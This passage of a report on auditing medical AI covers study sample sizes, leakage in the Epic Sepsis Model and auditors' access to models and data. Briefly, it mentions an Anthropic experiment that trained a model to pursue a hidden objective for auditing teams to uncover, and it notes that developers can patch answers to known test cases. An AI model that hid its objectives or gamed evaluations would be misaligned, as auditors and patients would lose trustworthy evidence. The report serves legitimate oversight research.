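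Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the sensitivities in the minority and the majority, *k* is the number of diseased majority patients for each diseased minority patient, and *p̄* is the sensitivity in the whole study. At 10% prevalence, the formula gives:

| Recruitment | Diseased minority patients | Diseased majority patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups | 199 | 199 | About 4,000 |
| Everyone who arrives, 12% from the minority | 102 | 745 | About 8,500 |

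The second study needs more than twice as many patients because most of them come from the majority, where extra cases add little to the comparison. Researchers can avoid this by oversampling, which means including more minority patients than their share of the population. Detecting smaller gaps takes far larger studies, even when the groups are the same size. To distinguish 85% from 90%, researchers would need about 690 diseased patients in each group, or nearly 14,000 patients in total.

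Oversampling reduces the work of testing and of establishing each patient's true diagnosis, but it may not save time. A hospital where 12% of patients belong to the minority will see about 16,700 people before it has seen 2,000 from that group. If the hospital has stored records, it can search them for past patients from the minority. A study that recruits new patients would do better to add hospitals that treat more patients from that group.

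The researchers must also weight the results by each group's share of the population when they report overall performance. The raw sensitivity in the equal-group study would be 85%, compared with 88.8% in the actual population, where the minority makes up 12%.

### Testing many subgroups

An auditor who tests every group in the data because of concerns about small subgroups is more likely to raise a false alarm. If there are no real gaps and each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 independent tests is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real subgroups overlap, so the exact figure will differ, but running many tests still makes a false alarm more likely.

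One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a gap counts as significant only if chance would produce one at least that large less than 0.25% of the time. This makes real gaps harder to find, so the equal-group study above would need about 380 diseased patients in each group instead of about 200.

A better plan for most audits is to choose a few comparisons in advance, because they matter clinically or because earlier evidence suggests a problem, and to make the study large enough to test them. The auditor can still explore other groups, as the hip fracture auditors did, and follow up any suspicious results.

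### Errors that more patients don't fix

A larger study gives a more precise answer, but that answer may apply to only one hospital. Researchers often set aside a random part of their data for testing, so the test images come from the same scanners and staff as the training images. A shortcut that works on the training images will then work on the test images too.

Badgeley and colleagues' hip fracture model had an AUC of 0.77 on a random sample of test images, and 0.76 after they matched patients by age and sex. Only the stricter matching described earlier showed that the model relied on shortcuts. Without it, a test on ten times as many x-rays from the same scanners would probably have given the same reassuring result.

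Record-keeping habits can mislead a model in a similar way. Badgeley and colleagues cite work by Agniel and colleagues on laboratory tests associated with patients' risk of death. For 68% of these tests, the time a doctor ordered the test predicted death better than the result did. A model trained on such records may partly learn when doctors at one hospital get worried, which could be a poor guide to patients elsewhere.

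A study's results don't cover the patients it excludes, however large the study is. Abulibdeh and colleagues found that 42% of the cardiovascular trials excluded pregnant women and almost all the trials excluded children. Exclusions can also follow from the developer's instructions. Epic advises hospitals to disregard version 2's sepsis scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The researchers' threshold caught 60% of the remaining cases there, or about 42% of all cases.

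Choosing a threshold on the test data makes a system look better than it is. Suppose a study has ten diseased patients, and the researchers pick the highest threshold that still catches nine of them. They would report a sensitivity of 90%, but on new patients from the same hospital the threshold would catch only 82% on average. With 200 diseased patients, the average would be 89.6%, so this bias almost disappears, but the threshold may still be wrong for another hospital.

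Leakage occurs when a test uses information the system wouldn't have in practice, or that would come too late to help. For example, x-rays of the same patient may end up in both training and test data, so the model partly recognizes the patient. A subtler kind of leakage affected the Epic Sepsis Model.

The people who run a study may have reasons to prefer one result. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, and 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome. Only 12 devices had results posted in the trial registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors reward start-ups for getting clearance and that insurers cover cleared devices without evidence of better outcomes. A developer may therefore see little to gain from a rigorous trial that could go badly.

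These figures don't prove that companies hid bad results. The researchers found trials through links on FDA pages, so they probably missed some, and some of those they found may not have finished. But anyone who relies on published studies can't know the results of the unpublished ones.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic's first sepsis model is a useful case because the internal evidence for it came from a large dataset. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic built and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. The data came from three health systems, and Epic's documents gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

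One of them was the University of Michigan's hospital, where Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversaw machine learning. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, nobody independent of Epic had validated the model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Singh and other Michigan researchers published the results of testing it on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019.

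They took the scores the model had calculated during each stay and compared them with a definition of sepsis close to the ones that US health agencies use. They counted only scores from before the onset of sepsis, since a later warning would be useless. The AUC was 0.63. At Michigan's alert threshold, a score of 6, the results were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
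| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case.

The researchers also asked whether the model would have helped the doctors. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but it missed 1,709 other patients with sepsis, about 40% of whom also didn't get timely antibiotics. The model therefore flagged about a fifth of the roughly 870 patients who didn't get antibiotics in time.

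### Why Epic's figures were higher

Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic identified it from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model had therefore learned to predict the cases clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized them. He considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not think the company's analysis was wrong.

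Epic replied that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It said a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one. Epic also pointed to the 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. It rejected the charge of secrecy and told Fierce Healthcare that customers could see the full formula and its accuracy figures (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*).

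Epic was right that each hospital has to set its own threshold, but this doesn't answer the main criticism. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. The threshold used missed 67% of cases, and a higher one would have missed more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that a hospital committee had chosen that threshold for Michigan's actual alerts, and that it lay within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Giving customers the formula helps them, but it doesn't let other researchers check Epic's results.

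Kamran and colleagues then looked for leakage in a larger set of 77,582 Michigan hospital stays. The first version of the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The researchers compared three ways of counting the scores. The strictest counted scores only up to the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

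| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did no better than guessing before doctors began to act, when a warning would be most useful. An analyst who included every score, including those from after doctors acted, could have reported that the model was excellent.

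Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47, because predicting sepsis earlier is harder and the record contains less data at that point. A simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's model fell further, which suggests that it depended more on what doctors had already done.

The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. In a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, it did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

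### Version 2

Epic's 2022 overhaul addressed several of these criticisms. The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that doctors from leading healthcare organizations had helped it choose this definition. Hospitals can also train the new version on their own patients' data.

Outside studies confirm that version 2 is better. Wong and colleagues tested both versions at four health systems, each of which had tuned version 2 to local data. Version 1's AUC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the encounters version 2 flagged involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. More than 100 organizations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

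One weakness of this comparison is that the hospitals were already using version 2's alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so a false alarm could count as a correct prediction. Sepsis rates did not change significantly after the hospitals switched versions, so this effect was probably small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from clinicians. They trained version 2 of the model on local data, then studied 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a northeastern US hospital group. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other common definitions. A developer who could choose the definition after seeing the results could therefore report noticeably better or worse performance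 for the same model.

They also repeated Kamran and colleagues' leakage test. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC didn't fall when they counted only scores from before the first antibiotic or blood culture order, but it fell to 0.75 when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff. Version 2 seems to depend much less on doctors' actions than version 1 did, though it may still depend on them somewhat. False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases, the model flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis.

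The Tufts study, which used version 2 without local training, found that measured performance also depends on how predictions are counted. The AUC was 0.86 when Tuttle and colleagues took one score per hospital stay, as most studies do. It averaged 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one, when they checked each hour's prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours. Silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, which hospitals do to spare their staff, reduced the AUC to 0.53, probably because early false alarms blocked later correct ones.

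The lack of local training may explain part of the low hourly figure. Wong and colleagues, and Dutta and colleagues, also evaluated individual predictions and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.86 for predictions covering the next 4 to 12 hours. But their methods differed from the one used at Tufts, so it is hard to say how much local training helped.

None of these studies shows whether patients do better when a hospital uses the model. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the model's alerts. That study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

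### What internal studies do well

Dutta and colleagues' study was itself internal, because a health system tested software on its own patients before deciding whether to use it. They calculated in advance the sample size they needed, kept the training and test periods separate, and checked performance each week for decline. Detailed records also let them compare three definitions of sepsis, and they reviewed 35 of those records to confirm that their software applied the definitions correctly. An outside auditor would struggle to do all this without the health system's help.

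Local studies also answer questions that no outside study can. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases differed so much between the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied that a fifth hospital would have to find its own. An editorial published with the 2021 Michigan study argued that health systems should support data scientists who can do such local studies, much as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients.

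A small internal study can reveal a serious failure, but it is weaker evidence that a system is safe. A system with 90% sensitivity has only about a one in 600 chance of missing five or more of ten diseased patients, so a hospital that sees five misses in its first ten such patients has good reason to stop and investigate. If the system finds all ten, the hospital has learned much less, because the true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%.

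### What pooling adds

Combining results from several hospitals helps most with rare harms and small subgroups. If ten hospitals each test a system on 300 patients and none finds a harm, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the harm rate of 0.1% for the combined results, compared with 1% for each hospital alone.

Each of the four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had between 30 and 68 sepsis cases among Asian patients, and together they had 198. If the model caught 60% of these cases, the 95% confidence interval would be about 42% to 75% for a site with 30 cases and 53% to 67% for all 198. The sites gained this precision without exchanging patient data, because each ran the same analysis separately and shared only its results.

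Pooling also lets researchers see how much performance varies, if they report each hospital separately. An average AUC for the four hospital systems would have hidden the difference between Michigan (0.82) and MetroHealth (0.92). But pooling can't remove an error that all the hospitals share. All four used the same definition of sepsis, which counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognized or treated would not appear as a missed case at any of them.

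## What outside evaluators need access to

The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis models already ran the software and held their own patients' records. An outside auditor starts with neither and usually has to ask at least two organizations for help. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) distinguish "upstream" information about how the system was designed, trained and tested from "downstream" information about what happens when people use it. The developer holds the upstream information, and the hospital holds the downstream information if anyone has collected it.

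Hospitals rarely have the upstream information to pass on. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar problem at Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, to answer requests for data about its software. When the state's auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely records, which delayed later audits.

If a medical product is built on another company's language model, the audit may also involve that company, because the product's developer may know little about how the model was trained. The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to give some of this information to companies that build on their models.

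### What each item can reveal

The table lists what an auditor would ask for and the harm that could go unnoticed without it.

| Item | Harm it can reveal | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version, with enough queries to test it | Errors that occur only in the version patients meet, or only in some runs | The developer updates the model or limits queries |
| Surrounding software, prompts and thresholds | Missed cases caused by a filter, an instruction or a badly chosen threshold | Trade secrets, and settings that differ between hospitals |
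| Test cases with outcomes and demographic fields | Missed diagnoses, and patient groups with more of them | Privacy rules, or nobody recorded the outcome or group |
| A description of the training data and labels | Label bias, and groups with few patients in the training data | The developer keeps it secret or never wrote it down |
| Logs of use, including overrides | Alerts that staff ignore, and wrong outputs that they accept | The software doesn't record what staff did |
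| Incident and complaint records | Rare harms, and harms that no test was designed to measure | Staff report few incidents, and lawyers worry about liability |
| Earlier evaluations, including failed ones | Known faults, and good results picked from many attempts | The developer has little reason to share bad results |
| Staff to question | Workarounds, and decisions that nobody documented | Staff are busy, bound by confidentiality or no longer there |

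The number of queries an evaluator can run matters most for language models. To catch advice that is unsafe in 5% of runs, an evaluator who runs 300 cases 59 times each would need 17,700 queries, and a developer could easily set a limit far below this.

Someone who tests only the model can miss faults in the surrounding software. Suppose 100 patients have a fracture, and a quality filter discards the x-rays of 20 who were in too much pain to lie still. The model finds 76 of the other 80 fractures. Its sensitivity is 95% on the images it reads, but only 76% of the patients with fractures are correctly flagged. A data flow diagram would reveal the filter, and Liu and colleagues recommend collecting documents for each component separately.

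A good description of the training data includes what the developer trained the system to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues could have found the racial bias in the care-management software without knowing that it predicted costs, but they would have had trouble explaining the bias or suggesting a better label. The usual documents are the datasheet and the model card, which briefly summarizes the model's design, version and performance. A model card alone is rarely enough, because it can easily leave out the patients the model serves badly.

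Logs and incident records are most useful together. Ten complaints could be alarming in 1,000 uses but reassuring in a million, and only the logs show how often staff used the system. When a doctor overrides an alert, the auditor also needs to know what happened to the patient, because the doctor may have spotted a false alarm or missed a sick patient.

Interviews can fill gaps in the documents. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates general AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report from the AI company Anthropic, it used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. A medical auditor would also need to interview hospital staff, since the developer may not know, for example, that nurses on one ward have silenced the system's alerts.

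### How deep the access should go

Researchers disagree about how far inside a model an auditor has to see. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish these kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit inputs and see outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer |
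| White-box | Examine everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and train it further |
| Outside-the-box | Read the code, documents, training data and results of internal tests |

Liu and colleagues think black-box testing on new cases, usually through a web portal or programming interface, gives most of the benefit of access to code and parameters (white-box access). They accept that white-box access can help with stress tests, but say developers rarely allow it because they want to protect their intellectual property. They also consider access to the full training data a low priority.

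Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. With white-box access, auditors can search for inputs that make the model fail by using its gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the output. They can also train the model further to check for harmful abilities that don't appear in normal use.

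People on both sides of the debate over access have something to gain. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI models.

Both papers want evaluators to have some outside-the-box access, which for Liu and colleagues includes datasheets, data flow diagrams and earlier evaluations. They disagree about access to the model's internals and the training data themselves. Whether evaluators need these probably depends on the system.

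The hip fracture model, a fixed image reader, is a good test because its auditors could examine every part of it. They found its most serious fault, the drop in sensitivity at Stanford, by running it on new x-rays, which an outsider could have done through an interface. Even with white-box access, they could not explain the drop. This is only one case, but it supports Liu and colleagues' position.

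The interface does have to return the model's score. If it returned only "fracture" or "no fracture", an auditor could still measure sensitivity, but not AUC or calibration. The auditor also couldn't have discovered that a lower threshold would catch nearly all the Stanford fractures.

White-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, would help more if the auditor had few local cases. Yang and colleagues needed this access to measure the demographic information their x-ray models encoded, which helped predict which models would be fairest at new hospitals. Access to the training images would add less, although the auditor needs some way to confirm that the developer didn't train the model on patients in the test set.

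Patient messages to a language model can vary in far more ways than hip x-rays. If a message could include or omit each of 20 details, there would be about a million versions, and running each one 59 times would take about 62 million queries. Black-box tests can still find common problems, such as the racial gap in triage that Wang and colleagues' swap test detected. But they are a poor way to find a dangerous answer that depends on an unusual combination of details.

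In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Four teams are too few to settle whether the extra access made the difference, and the fault was planted in a general model, not a medical one. Still, the result suggests that training data deserve a higher priority for language models than Liu and colleagues gave them for medical AI as a whole.

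*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum, because it provides concrete evidence about the system under audit, and considers when auditors should get more. For a model that reads medical images, an auditor could reasonably start with the developer's documents, well-labeled local cases and an interface that returns scores. White-box access seems more important for a chatbot that advises the public without a doctor checking its answers, or for a model that a hospital plans to train further on its own records.

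The auditor should state what access the developer and hospital provided, because finding no problems in 500 queries is weaker evidence than finding none in a full investigation. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for reporting this access and other details of an evaluation.

### Protecting patients and trade secrets

Developers and hospitals have good reason to worry about leaks. METR reported that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor holding patient records or an unreleased model would be a more attractive target.

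Several methods can reduce the risk, but each limits what the auditor can do.

In a secure room, auditors work on a computer that the developer or hospital controls, and they can't take copies away. They may have to travel, work to a fixed schedule and do without some of their usual tools. The host may also be able to see what they are investigating.

With remote query access, the auditor sends cases over the internet to a model that stays on the developer's servers. This is cheap, but it can expose patients' data, and the terms of use for databases such as MIMIC-IV forbid sending their data to public AI services. The developer can also see the test cases and might recognize the auditor's account. As a precaution, the auditor can send some cases through an ordinary hospital account and check whether the answers differ.

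Remote access can go deeper than black-box testing. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but can't copy its parameters. The developer has to build and maintain the interface, so auditors may need help from its engineers.

**Analysis that travels to the data.** The auditor sends the same program to every hospital. Each hospital runs it on its own records and returns only totals. MedPerf, an open platform from the industry group MLCommons, supports tests of medical AI that work this way. Sensitivity is easy to combine:

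Overall sensitivity = (F₁ + F₂ + …) / (D₁ + D₂ + …)

Here *D* is the number of patients with the disease at each hospital, and *F* is the number of them whom the system flags.

AUC is harder to combine across hospitals because it compares every ill patient with every healthy one, including patients at different hospitals. If one hospital's scores all run low, as they did at Stanford, each hospital's own AUC can be excellent even though a single threshold won't work for all of them. Hospitals can help by returning counts of ill and healthy patients in each score band.

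But a band that contains one patient from a small ethnic group could identify that person, so hospitals often withhold small counts. Withholding them removes information about the groups for which the auditor has the least data. The auditor also can't look at individual errors, so someone at each hospital would have to do that.

A confidentiality agreement can forbid the auditor to reveal certain information. It is quick to arrange and puts few limits on testing, but it may prevent the auditor from publishing the evidence for a finding. Kalkar and colleagues propose penalizing auditors who mishandle secrets, for example by withdrawing their official status. They would not allow companies to use confidentiality to withhold necessary evidence or suppress important results.

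With a **sealed test set**, the auditor keeps the test cases secret so that the developer can't train on them. This works only if the model runs somewhere the developer can't see the cases. The auditor must also pay to collect, label and eventually replace them.

Results from a sealed test set also become less reliable if developers can submit many versions. Suppose the set contains 200 patients with the disease and a developer submits 20 versions that all have a true sensitivity of 90%. If their errors were independent, the highest measured sensitivity would be nearly 94% by chance. Real versions tend to make similar mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller, but auditors should still limit the number of attempts and report how many there were.

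### Embedded evaluators

The most detailed public examples of access agreements come from general AI. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, published a standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. It sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations, including on access and independence.

Some AI companies have since let outside evaluators work inside their organizations. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like" access. It explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The evaluators would see this information and publish their conclusions. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team had six members and Anthropic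 could not veto their reports.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Three of the arrangements show how much the terms can vary:

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over 11 weeks, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff | Six weeks, starting in December | Four months, with six staff |
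| What they can examine | Internal data, a private risk report and staff, in about 15 interviews | A handful of models, selected internal evaluations and transcripts | Models during training, evaluation and internal use, within agreed limits |
| What they can say about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | What access they requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected their conclusions | The conditions and limitations of their work |

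The details about METR come from its November report and from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The other details come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's commitment.

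Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding outside evaluators because tests of a finished model miss many risks that depend partly on the procedures and controls around it. The same is true of clinical AI, but there the most important procedures are usually the hospital's. An embedded medical auditor would probably learn more from weeks on the wards, watching how staff handle alerts, than from the same time in the developer's office.

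METR's assessment, which used this kind of access, took about 28 person-weeks. Auditors could not do the same for each of the more than 1,300 AI devices the FDA has authorized, so such assessments make more sense for widely used or high-risk products.

### Control over the report and the questions

An evaluator may have full access and still be unable to publish much of what it sees. METR used its access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

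Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on much of the evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, showing readers where the gaps are. The redactions also didn't prevent criticism. In a review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks were low but thought the company's models might already have crossed one of its early warning thresholds.

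Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. A similar rule in medicine could prevent an auditor from warning hospitals about an update before its release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the company's nonprofit parent, will receive the full report. Someone outside the management team will therefore have a chance to act on the findings, but the public would not know them.

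A reasonable rule for medical audits would let developers redact code, security details and patients' data, but never error rates, affected patient groups or the conditions under which the system fails. Developers could also have a fixed period before publication to correct factual mistakes in the report and fix faults in the system. If a fault is putting patients at risk, the auditor should be able to tell hospitals and the regulator immediately.

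Auditors' freedom to choose what they test matters as much as their freedom to report what they find. An auditor allowed to test only average accuracy can publish every result and still miss a failure in older patients. Kalkar and colleagues quote a survey report that calls an evaluation limited to what the developer chooses to show "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them".

Under one proposal, the evaluator would write a plan before testing begins, naming the question, the system version, the affected patients or users, the methods and the evidence needed. An oversight body would check that the evaluator's requests were proportionate, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. At OpenAI, by contrast, the company decides whether Transluce gets any additional access, although Transluce can appeal to executives and the safety committee.

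Kalkar and colleagues would also let an evaluator conclude that there was too little evidence to judge, so that a company couldn't get a better result by withholding information. The researchers work for organizations involved in AI evaluation, so they may benefit if their proposals create new demand for it. The arbitrator would also need legal powers that nobody currently has over most medical AI developers.

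Auditors also need protection from legal threats. A developer could claim that a critical report revealed trade secrets or broke the product's terms of use, and even a weak claim can be expensive to fight. A US discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. But the draft concerns catastrophic risks from the most advanced general models, so it would do little for someone auditing a sepsis score.

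### Access agreements in medicine

No medical AI company seems to have announced an arrangement like METR's. The Coalition for Health AI, a US group of health systems and technology companies, drafted an *Assurance Reporting Checklist (ARC) for Trustworthy Health AI* (2024) that relies much more on the organizations being reviewed. A "Reporter" from the developer or hospital collects the evidence, and then a "Reviewer", who may be an executive at the same organization, decides whether it meets each criterion. The coalition describes outside review as ideal but does not require it.

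In one of the checklist's illustrative examples, the Reporter states that outcomes are similar for all groups except Black patients, who have more emergency admissions. The Reviewer marks the criterion as partly met and asks which threshold the team chose and why. The checklist helps identify a possible harm, but the Reviewer has only documents and can't try another threshold to see whether the gap shrinks.

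AEF-1 might help medical auditors negotiate better terms, though it would need some changes. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applied it to a range of evaluation projects and found that it fitted some imperfectly, because it was designed for third-party evaluations of developers' systems. A medical version would also have to cover the hospital, which holds the outcome data, override logs and incident reports.

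Contracts may stop hospitals from sharing what they know. In a 2011 report on health technology and patient safety, the US Institute of Medicine warned that nondisclosure clauses in some software vendors' contracts discouraged users from sharing information about safety risks. Congress responded in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which bars developers of federally certified health-record software from restricting communication about matters such as usability, security and users' experiences. Many AI products, including most image readers, are not part of that certification program, so their developers can still ask for such clauses.

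It is hard to know how many hospitals have agreed to contract terms that prevent them from publishing poor results, because the contracts are usually confidential. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* had the same problem with general AI and had to judge access and independence from public information. Published studies don't show how common these terms are either. The University of Michigan was able to publish poor results for Epic's sepsis model, but a hospital whose contract prevented this would not appear in the literature.

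Hospitals have the most bargaining power before they buy. The Coalition for Health AI suggests they could require evidence from developers as part of the purchase. They could also ask for the right to run their own tests, export every score, bring in an outside auditor and share the results with regulators and other hospitals. A small hospital may struggle to get these terms alone, but hospitals that buy as a group could make them a condition of the sale.

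## From co-design to silent testing: the stages before clinicians see the output

Before a medical AI system affects patient care, its developers and the hospital can put it through four stages. In co-design, they decide with clinicians and patients what the system should do. They then test it on stored records, test it again on later patients or at other hospitals, and finally run it on current patients without showing clinicians the output.

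| Stage | Purpose | What the team measures | What an outside auditor can check | What should stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-design | Choose the problem, the outcome to predict, the action that follows and the errors that matter most | How common the problem is, and how many false alarms staff will accept | Who took part, and which decisions they changed | Nobody can say what staff should do after an alert |
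| Retrospective testing | See whether the system works on past patients | Sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration, by patient group | Whether each input was available at the time of the prediction | The system is no better than current practice, or works only after staff have acted |
| External validation | See whether it works in later periods and at other hospitals | The same measures, at the same threshold | Results from every site, including poor ones | Performance is below the agreed minimum where the system will be used |
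| Silent trial | See whether it works on live data | The same measures, plus missing data, delays and the number of alerts | A time-stamped log of every score, matched to outcomes | Staff could not handle the alerts, or accuracy drops and nobody can explain why |

CHARTwatch, a patient deterioration alert, is a useful example because *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes its early stages in detail, including what went wrong. It runs at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, on the general medicine ward, which has 78 beds and about 4,000 admissions a year. Every hour, it uses patients' age, sex, vital signs and laboratory results to estimate their risk of dying in hospital or needing intensive care.

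### Co-design with clinicians

Clinicians helped decide which of CHARTwatch's errors mattered most. They wanted few false alarms and recommended accepting two for each correct alert, a positive predictive value of 33%. The developers aimed for 40%. A stricter target requires a higher alert threshold, so the system misses more patients who deteriorate.

The choice of outcome affected how the hospital could use the predictions. The developers trained the model to predict deaths and transfers to intensive care, to a small unit for sicker patients, or to palliative care. The palliative care team now gets a daily list of patients newly classed as high risk and asks the patients' doctors whether a consultation would help. But transfers depend on doctors' decisions as well as on how ill patients are, so the model partly predicts local practice.

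At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, co-design changed who received the alerts. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) explain in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that earlier alerts had exhausted staff without improving patients' outcomes. The clinicians who helped design the replacement system, Sepsis Watch, therefore chose to have its alerts go to rapid response nurses instead of emergency staff. A nurse reviews the patient and phones the emergency doctor, who must confirm sepsis before the patient goes on the treatment list.

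The designers also met repeatedly with these nurses to revise the software. They removed a "snooze" setting that hid patients from the screen for 12 hours, and turned a planned display of risk scores into a tool for tracking treatment.

Clinicians clearly changed both products, but neither hospital built a comparison version without their help, so it is hard to say how much patients benefited. An auditor can look through meeting notes and early designs for decisions that clinicians reversed. If there are none, the consultation may have been a formality.

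### Patient panels

The published lists of the people who designed Sepsis Watch and of those who oversaw CHARTwatch's introduction include doctors, nurses and data specialists, but no patients. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) write in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* that US healthcare organizations largely exclude patients from decisions about AI.

Stanford Health Care in California has a panel of patients that helps assess the ethics of proposed AI tools. The hospital recruited 14 patients and trained them in the basics of AI, according to Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026).

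In the process described in Stanford HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, each assessment starts with a plain-English description of the tool, including what is known about its performance. Four panel members then discuss possible problems on a video call with a moderator. Ethicists combine the panel's views with those of clinicians and developers, and make recommendations to hospital leaders. The hospital pays the panel members, and all of them can suggest changes to the draft report.

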